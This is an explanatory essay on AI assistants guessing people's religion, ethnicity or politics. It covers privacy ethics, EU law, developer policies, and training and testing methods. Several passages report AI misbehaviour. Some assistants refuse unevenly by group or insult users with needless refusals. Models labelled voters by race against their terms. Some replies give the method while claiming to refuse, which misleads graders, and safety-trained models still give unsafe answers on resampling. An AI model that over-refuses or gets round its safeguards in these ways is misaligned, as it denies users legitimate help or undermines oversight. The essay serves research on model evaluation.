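Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed that the rules of the setting in which people share information still apply to it afterwards. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness, and the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's boss. *The danger of contextual integrity*, though critical of this idea, acknowledges that it has become perhaps the leading theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

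Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists five things to check: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the condition on which it is shared (for example, in confidence or with consent). Changing one of them can change whether sharing the information is appropriate. For example, voters expect to know how their representatives vote, but they don't expect officials to know how individual citizens vote.

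The senator has spoken publicly about her faith, so an assistant breaks no rule by repeating what she said. The applicant sent her details so that the manager could judge whether she can do the job, but he wants to use them to infer her politics. If Mrs Haddad tells the man next door that she is fasting for Ramadan, she chooses whom to tell and when, but she loses that choice if an assistant tells him she is Muslim.

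Her name and scarf are in plain view, but Nissenbaum argues that the looser rules for such evidence don't carry over to conclusions drawn from it. People who accept that Facebook knows who their friends are may still be appalled if it infers from this that they are gay, because they expected Facebook to learn that only if they posted it.

Nissenbaum's theory starts with a presumption in favour of existing customs, which is a weakness here because customs allow plenty of guessing. In Northern Ireland, people have long worked out whether a stranger is Catholic or Protestant from a first name or a school. Nissenbaum allows for overturning a custom by asking whose interests it serves and whether it suits the purposes of the setting, but people can disagree about the answers.

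In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt say that a practice can be common without being justified. They propose a new legal right for people about whom organisations draw risky conclusions. Before using such conclusions on a large scale, an organisation would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for them, that the conclusions are relevant to its purpose, and that its methods are reliable. The person could challenge a conclusion afterwards, but the organisation wouldn't have to change it.

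The manager's request would fail all three tests. An applicant's hobbies are a poor basis for judging her politics, her politics have nothing to do with most jobs, and one application is weak evidence. Wachter and Mittelstadt are especially worried about conclusions that affect important decisions but that nobody can check. If a company wrongly lists someone as a homeowner, she can prove that she rents, but she would find it much harder to disprove that she is "likely to be conservative".

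A guess about Mrs Haddad might pass the reliability test, but the user hasn't given a purpose that makes her religion relevant. The proposed right wouldn't apply to him anyway, since it covers organisations and not private individuals asking about a neighbour. The assistant can still consider what he needs the answer for, which is often something it can help with.

The philosopher Rima Basu makes the most demanding argument, that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* describes a man at a conference dinner who demands a refill from a fellow diner, a philosopher. He assumes the philosopher is a waiter because most of the philosophers there are white and most of the waiters aren't. He can say that he followed the evidence, but Basu thinks he owes an apology for his belief as well as for the demand.

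She also imagines a racist hermit who finds a photograph of a man called Sanjeev in a discarded newsletter and decides that he smells of curry. Sanjeev has in fact just made curry. He will never hear of the hermit's belief, and the hermit will never act on it. Basu holds that the hermit has still wronged Sanjeev, much as an unfaithful partner wrongs someone who never finds out.

Philosophers call this doxastic wronging, from the Greek word for belief. *Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* argues that a belief can wrong someone without being false or unflattering. This matters for Mrs Haddad, since the guess about her may be true and calling someone a Muslim is no insult. Basu's explanation of the wrong would also cover her case. Sherlock Holmes annoys people even when he is right about something trivial, such as Watson's fondness for custard tarts, because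 he treats them as objects to study and predict. Someone who works out Mrs Haddad's religion from clues hasn't consulted her, unlike someone who accepts what the senator says about her own faith.

The hermit is a less convincing case than the diner because the hermit, unlike an unfaithful partner, has not broken a promise. *There is no such thing as doxastic wrongdoing* denies that a belief can itself wrong anyone, and separates the belief from surrounding faults, which might include the hermit's readiness to believe a stereotype. But someone who rejects Basu's theory could still object to an assistant answering the man next door, because the assistant would be telling him something about a woman he will see every day, not just holding a belief about her.

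### The case for answering freely

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends what he calls the Inference Principle, under which anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Jones often tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data, discovers that owners of that truck tend to vote Republican, and uses the model to estimate how Jones votes. Jones would rather Tim didn't know. Mainz can't see where a violation could have occurred, since Tim did nothing wrong at any step.

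Mainz argues against two other philosophers, Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson, who think people can keep a right to privacy over things they revealed by accident. They imagine an actress, Annabel, who posts her DNA online to help research and doesn't realise that it reveals a rare disorder. A researcher works this out and tells the newspapers. Mainz replies that if the inference itself violated her rights, ordinary life would become absurd. Tim, who knows what he could infer from the truck, would have to put his fingers in his ears whenever Jones started talking about it.

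That is a good argument against policing what people think. It doesn't excuse the researcher, whose worst act was going to the newspapers, and Mainz accepts that people can use an inference wrongly. He also suggests that asking someone for information to draw a conclusion they wouldn't want drawn may count as deception, which his principle doesn't protect. An interviewer who chats about cars to find out how applicants vote may be deceiving them in this way.

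The man next door obtained his evidence legitimately, so on Mainz's view he may conclude what he likes about Mrs Haddad, with or without a computer. This is a strong reason to think that an assistant's answer wouldn't violate her right to privacy, though his freedom to guess doesn't oblige anyone to help him.

People also make guesses like his all the time. *Differences that make a difference* calls profiling "a universal feature of human cognition and practice", and people probably couldn't get through a day without it. But the article also describes an ambitious young woman whose prospective employer expects women to leave work to raise children. She may object, "Don't judge me by my group!"

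Refusing to use such information has a drawback. In *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (2011), the philosopher Tamar Gendler argues that people who live in a racially divided society and reject its prejudices can either ignore facts about how common various traits are in each group, or learn those facts and then work to control the associations. Her "sad conclusion" is that such a society seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable". *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* quotes this conclusion and disputes it.

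One of Gendler's examples is the historian John Hope Franklin. In 1995 he was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club, a private club in Washington, when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. If most of the Black people in the building worked there, the odds favoured her assumption. But the club's attendants wore uniforms, as Franklin pointed out to her, and he wasn't wearing one. She had used a statistic about a group when she had much better evidence about the man. The user with a new neighbour can also get better evidence by talking to her.

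Group averages can also be weaker evidence about an individual than people think. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu imagines a waiter, Spencer, who cites studies showing that Black diners tip less on average and concludes that the Black diner at his table will tip badly. Basu argues that Spencer wrongs the diner even if his belief is rational. The belief may not be rational, because two groups can have different averages even when most people in both tip well.

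People can sometimes allow for a statistic without deciding which group someone belongs to. If the man next door wants to invite Mrs Haddad to a barbecue, he would be foolish to serve only pork. He can buy chicken and vegetables and ask all his guests what they don't eat, which will also help if one of them is vegetarian or allergic to nuts.

An assistant should also know about stereotypes. The Brains Blog's *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue* points out that someone who didn't know them couldn't recognise when another person was suffering because of them. If Mrs Haddad's daughter asks why a stranger on the bus called her mother a terrorist, the assistant needs to know what some people assume about women in headscarves.

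Refusals can also do harm. An assistant that calls the senator's faith "a sensitive topic" makes being Catholic sound like something to hide. Guessing that one man is Swedish but refusing to guess that another is Pakistani is worse. The small image model that refused most often when the person in the picture was Asian had this fault, whatever the reason. A developer can check for it by asking the same question about many groups.

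A refusal can also insult the user. He may want to know whether to wish his neighbour, Mrs Haddad, a happy Eid, or he may be a Muslim himself and hope that she is too. A lecture on profiling would imply that he had bad motives. The assistant can avoid most of the insult by explaining that it is up to Mrs Haddad whether to share her religion, without suggesting that the subject is shameful or that he means harm.

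### An assistant and a curious neighbour

Scale is one reason to hold an assistant to a higher standard than people, who guess at their neighbours' religion every day. A man who guesses about Mrs Haddad makes one guess, but a developer that trains an assistant to answer him also trains it to answer everyone else who asks such a question, including the few who want to drive a neighbour out.

Human guesses also vary, which gives people some protection. Suppose each of five employers has a 30% chance of wrongly taking an applicant for a conservative and rejecting her for it. If they judge independently, all five will do so about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). If they all ask the same assistant and get the same answer, all five could reject her 30% of the time, and she might never find out why.

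The other reason is that an assistant's guess may carry more authority than a neighbour's. When the man next door says "I reckon she's Muslim", his friends know he is guessing from a scarf and a letterbox. The same words from an assistant may sound like the result of a search, particularly if he pastes them into the street's group chat. Mrs Haddad can correct a neighbour's mistake if she hears about it, but she is less likely to know that he asked an assistant.

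These arguments have limits. A curious man may never share the cautious answer he gets, and he can already see the scarf. Scale also multiplies the harm of needless refusals. And it doesn't justify refusing the questions about the senator or the surname, because those answers contain no guess for the assistant to repeat.

### Four answers

For the surname, the assistant can say: "Haddad is Arabic for 'blacksmith'. It's common in Lebanon and Syria, among both Christians and Muslims, and some Jewish families from North Africa have it too." Deciding whether to mention religion is harder when a surname belongs almost entirely to one religious group. Even if the user has just mentioned a neighbour with that name, the user could find the religious association in any reference book, and leaving it out would make the answer worse for everyone else who asks. Some people would still leave it out in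 that case.

An assistant could answer the question about the senator by saying, "Yes. She has described herself as Catholic, for example in an interview last March, when she said she goes to Mass every week." The right answer is less clear when a private person has said something similar to a smaller audience. Suppose Mrs Haddad once wrote about Ramadan in an online cooking group with 200 members. Some would say she made her faith public. Nissenbaum's theory suggests that she told only the group, and that an assistant shouldn't search for the post on behalf of the man next door. If she had written a column about her faith in the local newspaper, the assistant could reasonably mention it.

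For Mrs Haddad herself: "I'd rather not guess, because that's for her to tell you. Many Muslim women cover their hair, and so do some Christian and Jewish women. If you're thinking of having her round, you could ask whether there's anything she doesn't eat." (If the user is blind, the assistant should also describe the scarf when asked what she is wearing.)

Many sensible people would prefer the assistant to answer "quite possibly, but I can't be sure". That answer is accurate and tells the user little he hadn't worked out, while declining may seem coy. The case for declining is that he loses almost nothing, because he can get to know her, and the assistant avoids backing up the guess of a user with worse motives. Neither answer is a serious mistake for a single question from someone who sounds friendly.

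The manager should get a firmer reply: "You can't reliably tell from an application how someone votes, and I wouldn't use it to guess. I can compare her experience with the job description, or write interview questions for you to ask every candidate." A political party hiring someone to run its campaign has a good reason to care, but it can ask all the applicants whether they support its aims.

The applicant may have listed a role as treasurer of a conservative student society. If the manager asks for a summary of her experience, the assistant should include the role, because she chose to mention it and it shows that she has handled a budget. If he asks only about her politics, people could reasonably disagree about whether the assistant should mention the role. Repeating what she wrote isn't guessing, but it would help him screen her for her views. The assistant would do better to tell him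 about her experience with budgets.

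## European law and the developers' terms of use

In the European Union, the law limits what an assistant may tell a manager about a job applicant or a man about his neighbour. The AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including some guesses about people's race, religion and politics from their faces or voices. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all kinds of personal data, including names and social media posts. Developers also set terms of use for their customers, and OpenAI's are stricter than either law in some places.

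### The ban on biometric categorisation

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that categorise individual people by their biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list five conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply: someone must supply or use an AI system, it must be a biometric categorisation system, it must categorise people individually, it must do so from their biometric data, and its aim must be to infer one of the listed traits. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

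Biometric data are personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics. Examples include faces and fingerprints, and the Commission also mentions DNA, gait and typing rhythm. The numbers that Kosinski's software produced from each face would surely qualify. An assistant's model also turns a photograph into numbers before it answers, so a guess based on a stranger's face probably falls under the definition too.

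The Commission excludes clothes and accessories, including scarves and crosses, so this article forbids a system to infer Mrs Haddad's religion from her face but not from her headscarf. This distinction is easy to apply to a program that only detects scarves. But a general model processes the whole picture, and neither the user nor the developer can easily tell which part produced the answer.

The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

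| Banned | Allowed under this article |
|---|---|
| Claiming to infer race from a voice | Sorting people by skin or eye colour |
| Claiming to infer religion from a face or tattoos | Analysing crime victims' DNA for their origin |
| Inferring users' politics from the faces in their photos, to target political messages | Letting shoppers preview a product on their own face |

Kingsoft said that its face-detection service couldn't actually identify Uyghurs. That defence wouldn't help a company in Europe, because of the word "claiming". A court seems unlikely to ban guesses at race but allow a Uyghur detector, though a seller might point out that the Act lists race but not ethnic origin, which the GDPR names separately.

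The ban does not cover categorising a whole group without looking at its members. But the Commission treats a system that estimates each passer-by's ethnicity as individual categorisation, even if the system's owner wants only a count. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats such estimates as group categorisation, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines. On the Commission's view, a European company that used AI to do the work of Airbnb's contractor would need an exception.

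One exception covers a feature that is part of another commercial service and technically necessary to it, such as the shopping preview. Political targeting on a social network does not qualify because the network can run without it. Another exception covers labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. Its main purpose is to let developers check that their training data include enough people from each group. It might also cover an audit of stored photographs, although the Commission gives no such example.

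This second exception also covers the police, and its limits are unclear. The Commission gives modest examples, such as sorting images of child abuse by hair colour or scars to help identify the victims. A broad reading could let a police force label its stored footage by race. A separate EU directive on police data would still forbid profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity or religion. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that agencies use only for national security.

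### When an assistant answers one user

The Act defines a biometric categorisation system as one "for the purpose of assigning natural persons to specific categories". Nobody built ChatGPT or Claude for that purpose, so a developer might conclude that the ban never applies to a general assistant.

The European Commission disagrees, saying that the bans cover general-purpose systems and that "use" includes misuse the developer never intended. If the manager uploads photographs of 40 applicants and asks an assistant for each one's ethnicity, he is the one using it for a banned purpose, and his company could be liable regardless of the developer's terms.

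The Act's duties for users don't apply to purely personal, non-professional activity, so they don't cover the man next door. A landlord who checks his tenants' faces can't rely on this exemption because he earns money from letting, and someone planning a crime against his neighbours can't rely on it either.

Developers remain responsible for what they supply even when the user is exempt. The Commission expects them not to release a general assistant that is reasonably likely to behave in a banned way, and to build in safeguards where feasible and proportionate. For bans that depend on a very specific purpose, including this one, the Commission accepts that developers may have to rely mainly on instructions and terms of use. They must still act if they learn that a customer is breaking the rules.

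None of this settles whether a developer breaks the law when its assistant guesses one stranger's race from one photograph. The question became harder in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ban systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. A developer breaks that ban if it intends its system to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable result and it lacks adequate safeguards. The legislators wrote no similar test for biometric categorisation.

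A developer could argue that lawmakers left the test out of the older ban because only purpose-built systems count. Opponents could reply that the test limits the newer ban, so a ban without it should reach further. For a single answer, the developer seems to have the better argument, because the definition depends on purpose. That argument is much weaker if the developer knows that a customer is sorting thousands of faces and lets it continue.

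### Inferred traits under the GDPR

The ban applies only to biometric data, which doesn't include names or Reddit comments. It therefore doesn't cover BISG, lists of Druze surnames or guesses at people's politics from their posts. The Commission expressly excludes social media activity.

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids organisations to process data revealing a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, among other things, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented, where the person has clearly made the information public, and where a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

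The reach of Article 9 depends largely on what counts as "revealing" a sensitive trait. In August 2022 the Court of Justice held that the article protects data from which a reader could deduce such a trait, as well as data that states one (case C-184/20). The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that made the heads of publicly funded bodies declare their private interests. Officials published parts of the declarations online, including the name of a husband, wife or partner. A partner's name isn't sensitive by itself, but it can show that someone is gay.

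In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court added that it does not matter whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company was looking for it. Future of Privacy Forum reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, considers that an inference about a sensitive trait can itself be special category data. The ethnicity column in the loan file would therefore have this protection even if a third of its labels were wrong.

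Taken to its limit, this reasoning would mean that every customer list contains special category data, because a surname like Kowalczyk suggests Polish origin. Every shop would then need an exception to keep its list. A sensible court would look at whether anyone uses the names to work out people's origins, but the Meta ruling makes that distinction difficult to defend, since the company's aim isn't supposed to matter.

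The GDPR, like the AI Act, exempts individuals who act for purely personal or household reasons. Mrs Haddad's next-door neighbour can ask about her without breaking the GDPR, but he could lose the exemption if he publishes the answer. In 2003, under an earlier law with the same exemption, the European Court of Justice refused to apply it to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover sharing the answer in a closed group chat for one street.

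The household exemption doesn't extend to the company that supplies the means of processing the data. If a court held the developer responsible for its assistant's answers, the developer would need an exception to tell the man that Mrs Haddad is probably Muslim. It is hard to see which one would apply, because she hasn't consented or made her religion public. The senator has made her religion public, so the developer could rely on that exception in her case. The developer could rely on explicit consent for the user who asks how he himself probably votes.

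Suppose a blind woman uploads her own portrait and asks what race people would take her for. She can consent under the GDPR, but the AI Act's ban has no exception for consent. It would be odd if a ban meant to protect people from being classified without their knowledge stopped her from asking about her own face. The AI Act also states that it doesn't affect the GDPR, and the Future of Privacy Forum argues that regulators need to explain how the two laws fit together.

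### Bias testing and the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus is a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The part on AI has been law since July 27, 2026, but the part on data protection is still under negotiation.

The new AI rules make it easier to test for discrimination. The original Act let only the developers of high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, use special category data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to companies that use such systems, and to the developers and users of other AI systems and models. According to the National Law Review, EU data protection bodies urged legislators in January 2026 to allow this only where strictly necessary, and the final text includes that limit.

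A company that relies on Article 4a has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- It limits reuse of the sensitive data and protects them, for example by replacing names with codes.
- It controls and records who has access.
- It doesn't pass the data to anyone else or let others see them.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
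- It records why it needed them.

A European bank that uses AI to score loan applicants could try to rely on this. But it would probably breach the fourth condition if it pasted the applicants' names into a chatbot for labelling. A program that runs on the bank's own computers and deletes the estimates afterwards fits the conditions much better. A regulator might still ask why the bank didn't invite applicants to state their ethnicity, which would be more accurate.

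Article 4a covers bias in AI systems but not in human decisions, such as those of the car dealers who set Ally's markups or the hosts in Airbnb's study. A European company with the same problem would need a different exception under the GDPR, such as consent. Article 4a would suit Meta's advertising system better, because software decides who sees each advertisement.

The proposed GDPR changes aren't law. The Council of the EU announced on October 21, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that the member states had agreed on a negotiating position. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data and will now enter talks with the other EU institutions. Rudl (2026) criticizes the position in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, summing it up as more AI training and less data protection.

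Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports a proposed new exception to Article 9 for special category data that appear incidentally in AI training. The exception would help a developer whose training text happens to mention people's religions. It is unlikely to help with the question about Mrs Haddad, because a guess that a user asks for isn't incidental.

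### Who can enforce the ban

Most of the AI Act's remaining rules began to apply on August 2, 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. High-risk systems include those that infer sensitive traits from biometric data but aren't banned.

With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It therefore supervises ChatGPT, while national authorities supervise recruitment firms that build their own tools on OpenAI's model and companies that only use ChatGPT.

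The AI Office can demand access to a system, inspect offices and question staff. It can also accept a developer's promise to change something and make the promise binding. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A national authority that suspects such a developer of a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. Anyone can complain, including Mrs Haddad, but she would first have to find out that somebody had asked an assistant about her.

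### What the terms forbid

The Commission expects developers' terms to prohibit the banned uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit several of them, including predicting crime from personal traits alone and inferring emotions at work.

One clause goes much further than the Act by forbidding customers to evaluate or classify individuals by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, "including social scoring, profiling, or inferring sensitive attributes". Because the clause isn't limited to biometric data, it also covers inferences from names and posts. The October 2025 version had the same wording.

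Taken literally, the clause forbids far too much. It would prohibit a manager from using ChatGPT to help with a performance review, because the review evaluates someone's behaviour. It would also prohibit a man from asking ChatGPT to guess how he votes, because that means inferring a sensitive attribute and the clause makes no exception for a user's own.

The clause would also forbid the audits in the Ally and Meta cases if the auditors used OpenAI's services for them, because both audits involve inferring individual people's race, whatever happens to the results. Having ChatGPT write the BISG program might also break the clause, since the customer would be using the service for the purpose of inferring race.

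OpenAI could defend a narrower reading, in which the clause covers evaluating or classifying people and mentions inference only as an example. An audit evaluates the lender, not the borrowers. This is a reasonable account of what OpenAI probably wants to prevent, but the auditor still has to classify the borrowers, and a cautious bank's lawyers might not take the risk.

OpenAI can also grant exceptions to specific partners for uses that benefit society and have safeguards. A large bank might get one. A regulator might also need separate approval, because the policy restricts use for law enforcement. A tenants' group or a doctoral student is less likely to apply or succeed. OpenAI would do better to write an exception for measuring discrimination into the policy itself, with conditions like those in Article 4a.

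OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* are more precise. Campaigns may analyse data for budgeting, policy development and trends, but they may not use OpenAI's services to decide which voter gets which message. The page also repeats the limit on inferring sensitive attributes. A campaign that ranked 10,000 faces by likely politics to choose whom to contact would therefore break OpenAI's terms and, in the EU, the AI Act.

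Other developers have worded their limits differently. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 closely followed the AI Act, barring customers from using Claude in systems that infer race, religion or politics from biometric data. That clause alone wouldn't stop an audit based on names. Meta's terms for its Llama 4 models barred users from inferring sensitive information about people unless they had a legal right to do so, so what is allowed depends on each country's law. Google's policy of December 2024 had no specific clause on inferring traits. It prohibited tracking people without their consent and using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent, but allowed exceptions where the public benefit outweighed the harm.

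Meta's approach would permit most honest audits, but it offers little protection where the government is the threat. For example, Chinese law is unlikely to stop the Chinese police from making a list of Uyghurs.

### Rules for customers and rules for models

Terms of use set out what customers may do, and the developer enforces them mainly by closing accounts. They don't determine how the model replies. In Dasanaike's October tests, OpenAI's models labelled thousands of voters by race, which the company's terms, read literally, forbid.

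OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the behaviour the company wants from its models and trains them towards. One of its highest principles rules out using the models to facilitate "persecution or mass surveillance". That clearly covers a police list of Uyghurs, whether the request is for labels, software or a proposal. OpenAI also promises to protect "individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". This phrase fits the user better than Mrs Haddad, who isn't interacting with the AI.

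A more detailed rule in the October 2025 version does protect other people. It bars the model from providing private or sensitive information about them, even if the information is online, and makes context part of the test. The rule applies to a request to find Mrs Haddad's post in the cooking group. It is less clear whether a guess at her religion counts as information about her, though a European lawyer would probably think so after the Court's Meta ruling.

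Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave, leaves more to Claude's judgement. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should weigh many values, including privacy, freedom from undue surveillance, access to information, fair treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups. If a bank wants help with a lending audit, privacy is a reason not to label the applicants, while fair treatment is a reason to help. Claude can consider both, whereas OpenAI's clause on sensitive attributes mentions neither. But the bank can't tell in advance how Claude will weigh them, and similar requests may get different answers.

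The two kinds of rule also depend on different evidence. A developer can ask a bank who will hold the audit file, put the answer in a contract and close the bank's account if it breaks the contract. A model in a conversation usually has only what the user says about who they are. OpenAI could therefore reasonably allow audits in its terms and still train its models to ask questions before they label a list of names. It would make less sense to forbid audits in the terms while the models label the names for anyone who asks.

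## Training and testing a model's behaviour

A developer's written rule changes a model's answers only if the developer trains the model to follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, found "significant and consistent discrepancies" between the rules and the replies to 2,360 prompts. Some such gaps probably come from the training examples, and others remain because the developer's tests don't cover them.

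### Writing the examples

"Don't guess a private person's religion" is too vague to train on. The people who write and grade the examples need to know whether "Many Muslim women cover their hair" counts as a guess about the woman in the photograph, and whether "quite possibly" does. Pairs of similar requests that need different answers make the line clearer:

| Answer | Decline |
|---|---|
| Where does the surname Haddad come from? | Is my neighbour Mrs Haddad Muslim? |
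| How do you think I vote? | How do you think my employee votes? |
| Which party uses this badge? | List everyone wearing this badge in these 5,000 photographs. |
| Write a program that compares loan approvals by estimated ethnicity and saves only the totals. | Write a program that puts a likely religion beside each tenant's name. |

The developer then collects many more prompts. Real conversations show how people phrase such questions, but they may contain few about, say, sects in Lebanon, so staff have to write those. Every group should appear both in requests the model should answer and in requests it should refuse. If most of the examples that mention Muslims end in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse when it sees the word "Muslim".

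Each prompt also needs a good answer, which a person or another model can write. After training, people and a grading model score the new model's replies, and the developer checks whether the model has got worse at anything else. The main training methods differ in what the example answers contain and what the grader rewards.

### Three ways to train

The simplest method pairs each forbidden question with a fixed refusal, as OpenAI did for GPT-4V. Such examples are quick to write and easy to check, but the model has to infer the rule from them. A hundred refused questions about women in headscarves fit both "don't guess anyone's religion" and "don't discuss headscarves".

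OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the policy itself. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without using safety data. It then gives that model a prompt and the relevant part of the policy, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which can also read the policy, filters out bad examples. OpenAI removes the policy text from the remaining examples and trains the model on them, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model produces new answers and a grader with access to the policy rewards the good ones.

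This suits requests where the purpose matters. With the 10,000 loan applicants, a model could recall that the policy allows audits, with totals preferred to labels, and offer the bank a program. It can't do this if the policy is only "don't infer ethnicity", so the developer has to write down the reasons for the rule and its exceptions.

OpenAI trained o3 in this way, but o3 still had to choose between a full answer and a refusal. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how much that choice could depend on wording. They gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks. It answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the plainer one.

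Their alternative, safe-completion, keeps the reasoning over a policy but changes the reward. The model can answer in full, give a limited answer that stays within the policy, or decline and suggest something else. One grader scores the answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

An unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it is no use to anyone. A good suggestion counts as help even if the user doesn't get what he asked for. With invented scores, four replies to the man who asks whether Mrs Haddad is Muslim might compare like this:

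| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, she's Muslim." | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| "Quite possibly, but I can't be sure." | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| "I can't help with that." | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| "That's for her to tell you, but you could ask what she eats." | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The last reply scores highest by a narrow margin. If the safety grader gave the reply containing "quite possibly" 0.8 instead of 0.7, its overall score would be 0.64 and the model would learn to guess. The policy therefore has to specify how serious a hedged guess is, as well as whether the model may make one.

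Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers assessed both models' replies to prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. Automated graders scored replies to a larger set of about 9,000 prompts, which included requests to find or reveal other people's private information. Those requests are similar to attribute inference but not the same, so the results are encouraging for the neighbour's question but not conclusive.

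The method works less well for the list of names. A bank may want the column of inferred traits for an audit and a police force may want it for a round-up, but a grader that sees only the column can't distinguish the two. OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse when a user states a harmful aim, but few officials will state one. A developer could give the full column a low safety score and a program that reports only totals a high one, and the model would then learn to offer the program to both the bank and the police.

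None of these methods removes the model's underlying knowledge. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small open models on the policy reasoning of larger ones and then sent them various harmful requests. Many requests that got an unsafe reply the first time got a safe one more than half the time when the researchers sampled eight replies to each. The unsafe replies tended to resemble what the model would have written before its safety training. By picking the reply that least resembled that earlier writing, the researchers cut the success rate of attacks by about 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. A model trained to decline requests to infer someone's religion may therefore still answer them sometimes.

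### Checking the graders

A grading model can read thousands of replies in an hour, but its verdicts depend on its instructions. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) compared a person's grades with those of two models on the same 110 replies to surveillance requests. The models were tested with two sets of instructions, and only the longer set included the rule that a stated refusal followed by real help still counts as help. GPT-5 agreed with the person on 92.7% of replies with the longer instructions and 84.5% with the shorter ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 95.5% and 93.6%.

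In one of the replies, for example, ChatGPT was asked for a way to classify many people's politics from their writing. It described which features of language to measure and what kind of model to train, then said it couldn't provide a script. A grader that only checks for words like "can't" would record a refusal, even though the reply gave the user most of the method.

Searching for stock phrases takes even less work. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used a list of phrases such as "I can't assist with that" to detect refusals. This method would miss a model that answers "Unknown" beside every name. It could also count the careful reply about Mrs Haddad as a failure to refuse, because that reply contains no apology.

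People have to grade a sample to check the grading model, and some of these graders should come from outside the team that wrote the rule. Yuan and colleagues gave their human reviewers no policy, which showed whether ordinary readers agreed with OpenAI's idea of a safe answer. For religion and ethnicity, the reviewers should include people from the groups concerned, who may notice an insult in a refusal that others would find polite.

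### Building a test set

A useful test changes one thing at a time, so that the tester can tell what caused a change in the answer. For attribute inference, at least six things are worth changing:

| Factor | Examples |
|---|---|
| Trait | Ethnicity, religion, politics |
| Group | Swedish or Pakistani; Catholic, Jewish or Muslim |
| Medium | A name, photograph, voice recording, set of posts or shopping record |
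| Number of people | One or 10,000 |
| Stated purpose | None, curiosity, an audit, a police inquiry |
| Form of help | A label, or code that adds the labels |

Three traits, six groups for each, five media, two sizes, four purposes and two forms of help give 3 × 6 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 1,440 combinations. Testing all of them is expensive, and some make no sense. Changing one factor at a time from a single starting request takes only 17 prompts, but it can miss interactions between factors. For example, a stated purpose might not change how the model responds to a question about one neighbour, but greatly change how it responds to a request about a list of people. A reasonable compromise is to start from 20 quite different requests and vary each in the same way, which gives 340 prompts.

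Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect how often a model answers. Pipal and colleagues found that one wording of their request made Claude Haiku 4.5 refuse for 99% of the names in a trial. With the wording they chose, adding the voter's county cut the share of voters Haiku labelled from 53.8% to 31.1%, even though the county makes a good guess easier. They suggest that the county made the request look more like a question about an identifiable person. Tests should change the wording and the personal details separately, so that their effects can be distinguished. Tests should also vary the description of the user, since *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that the share of political questions Llama 3.1 8B declined differed by 17 percentage points with the described user's race.

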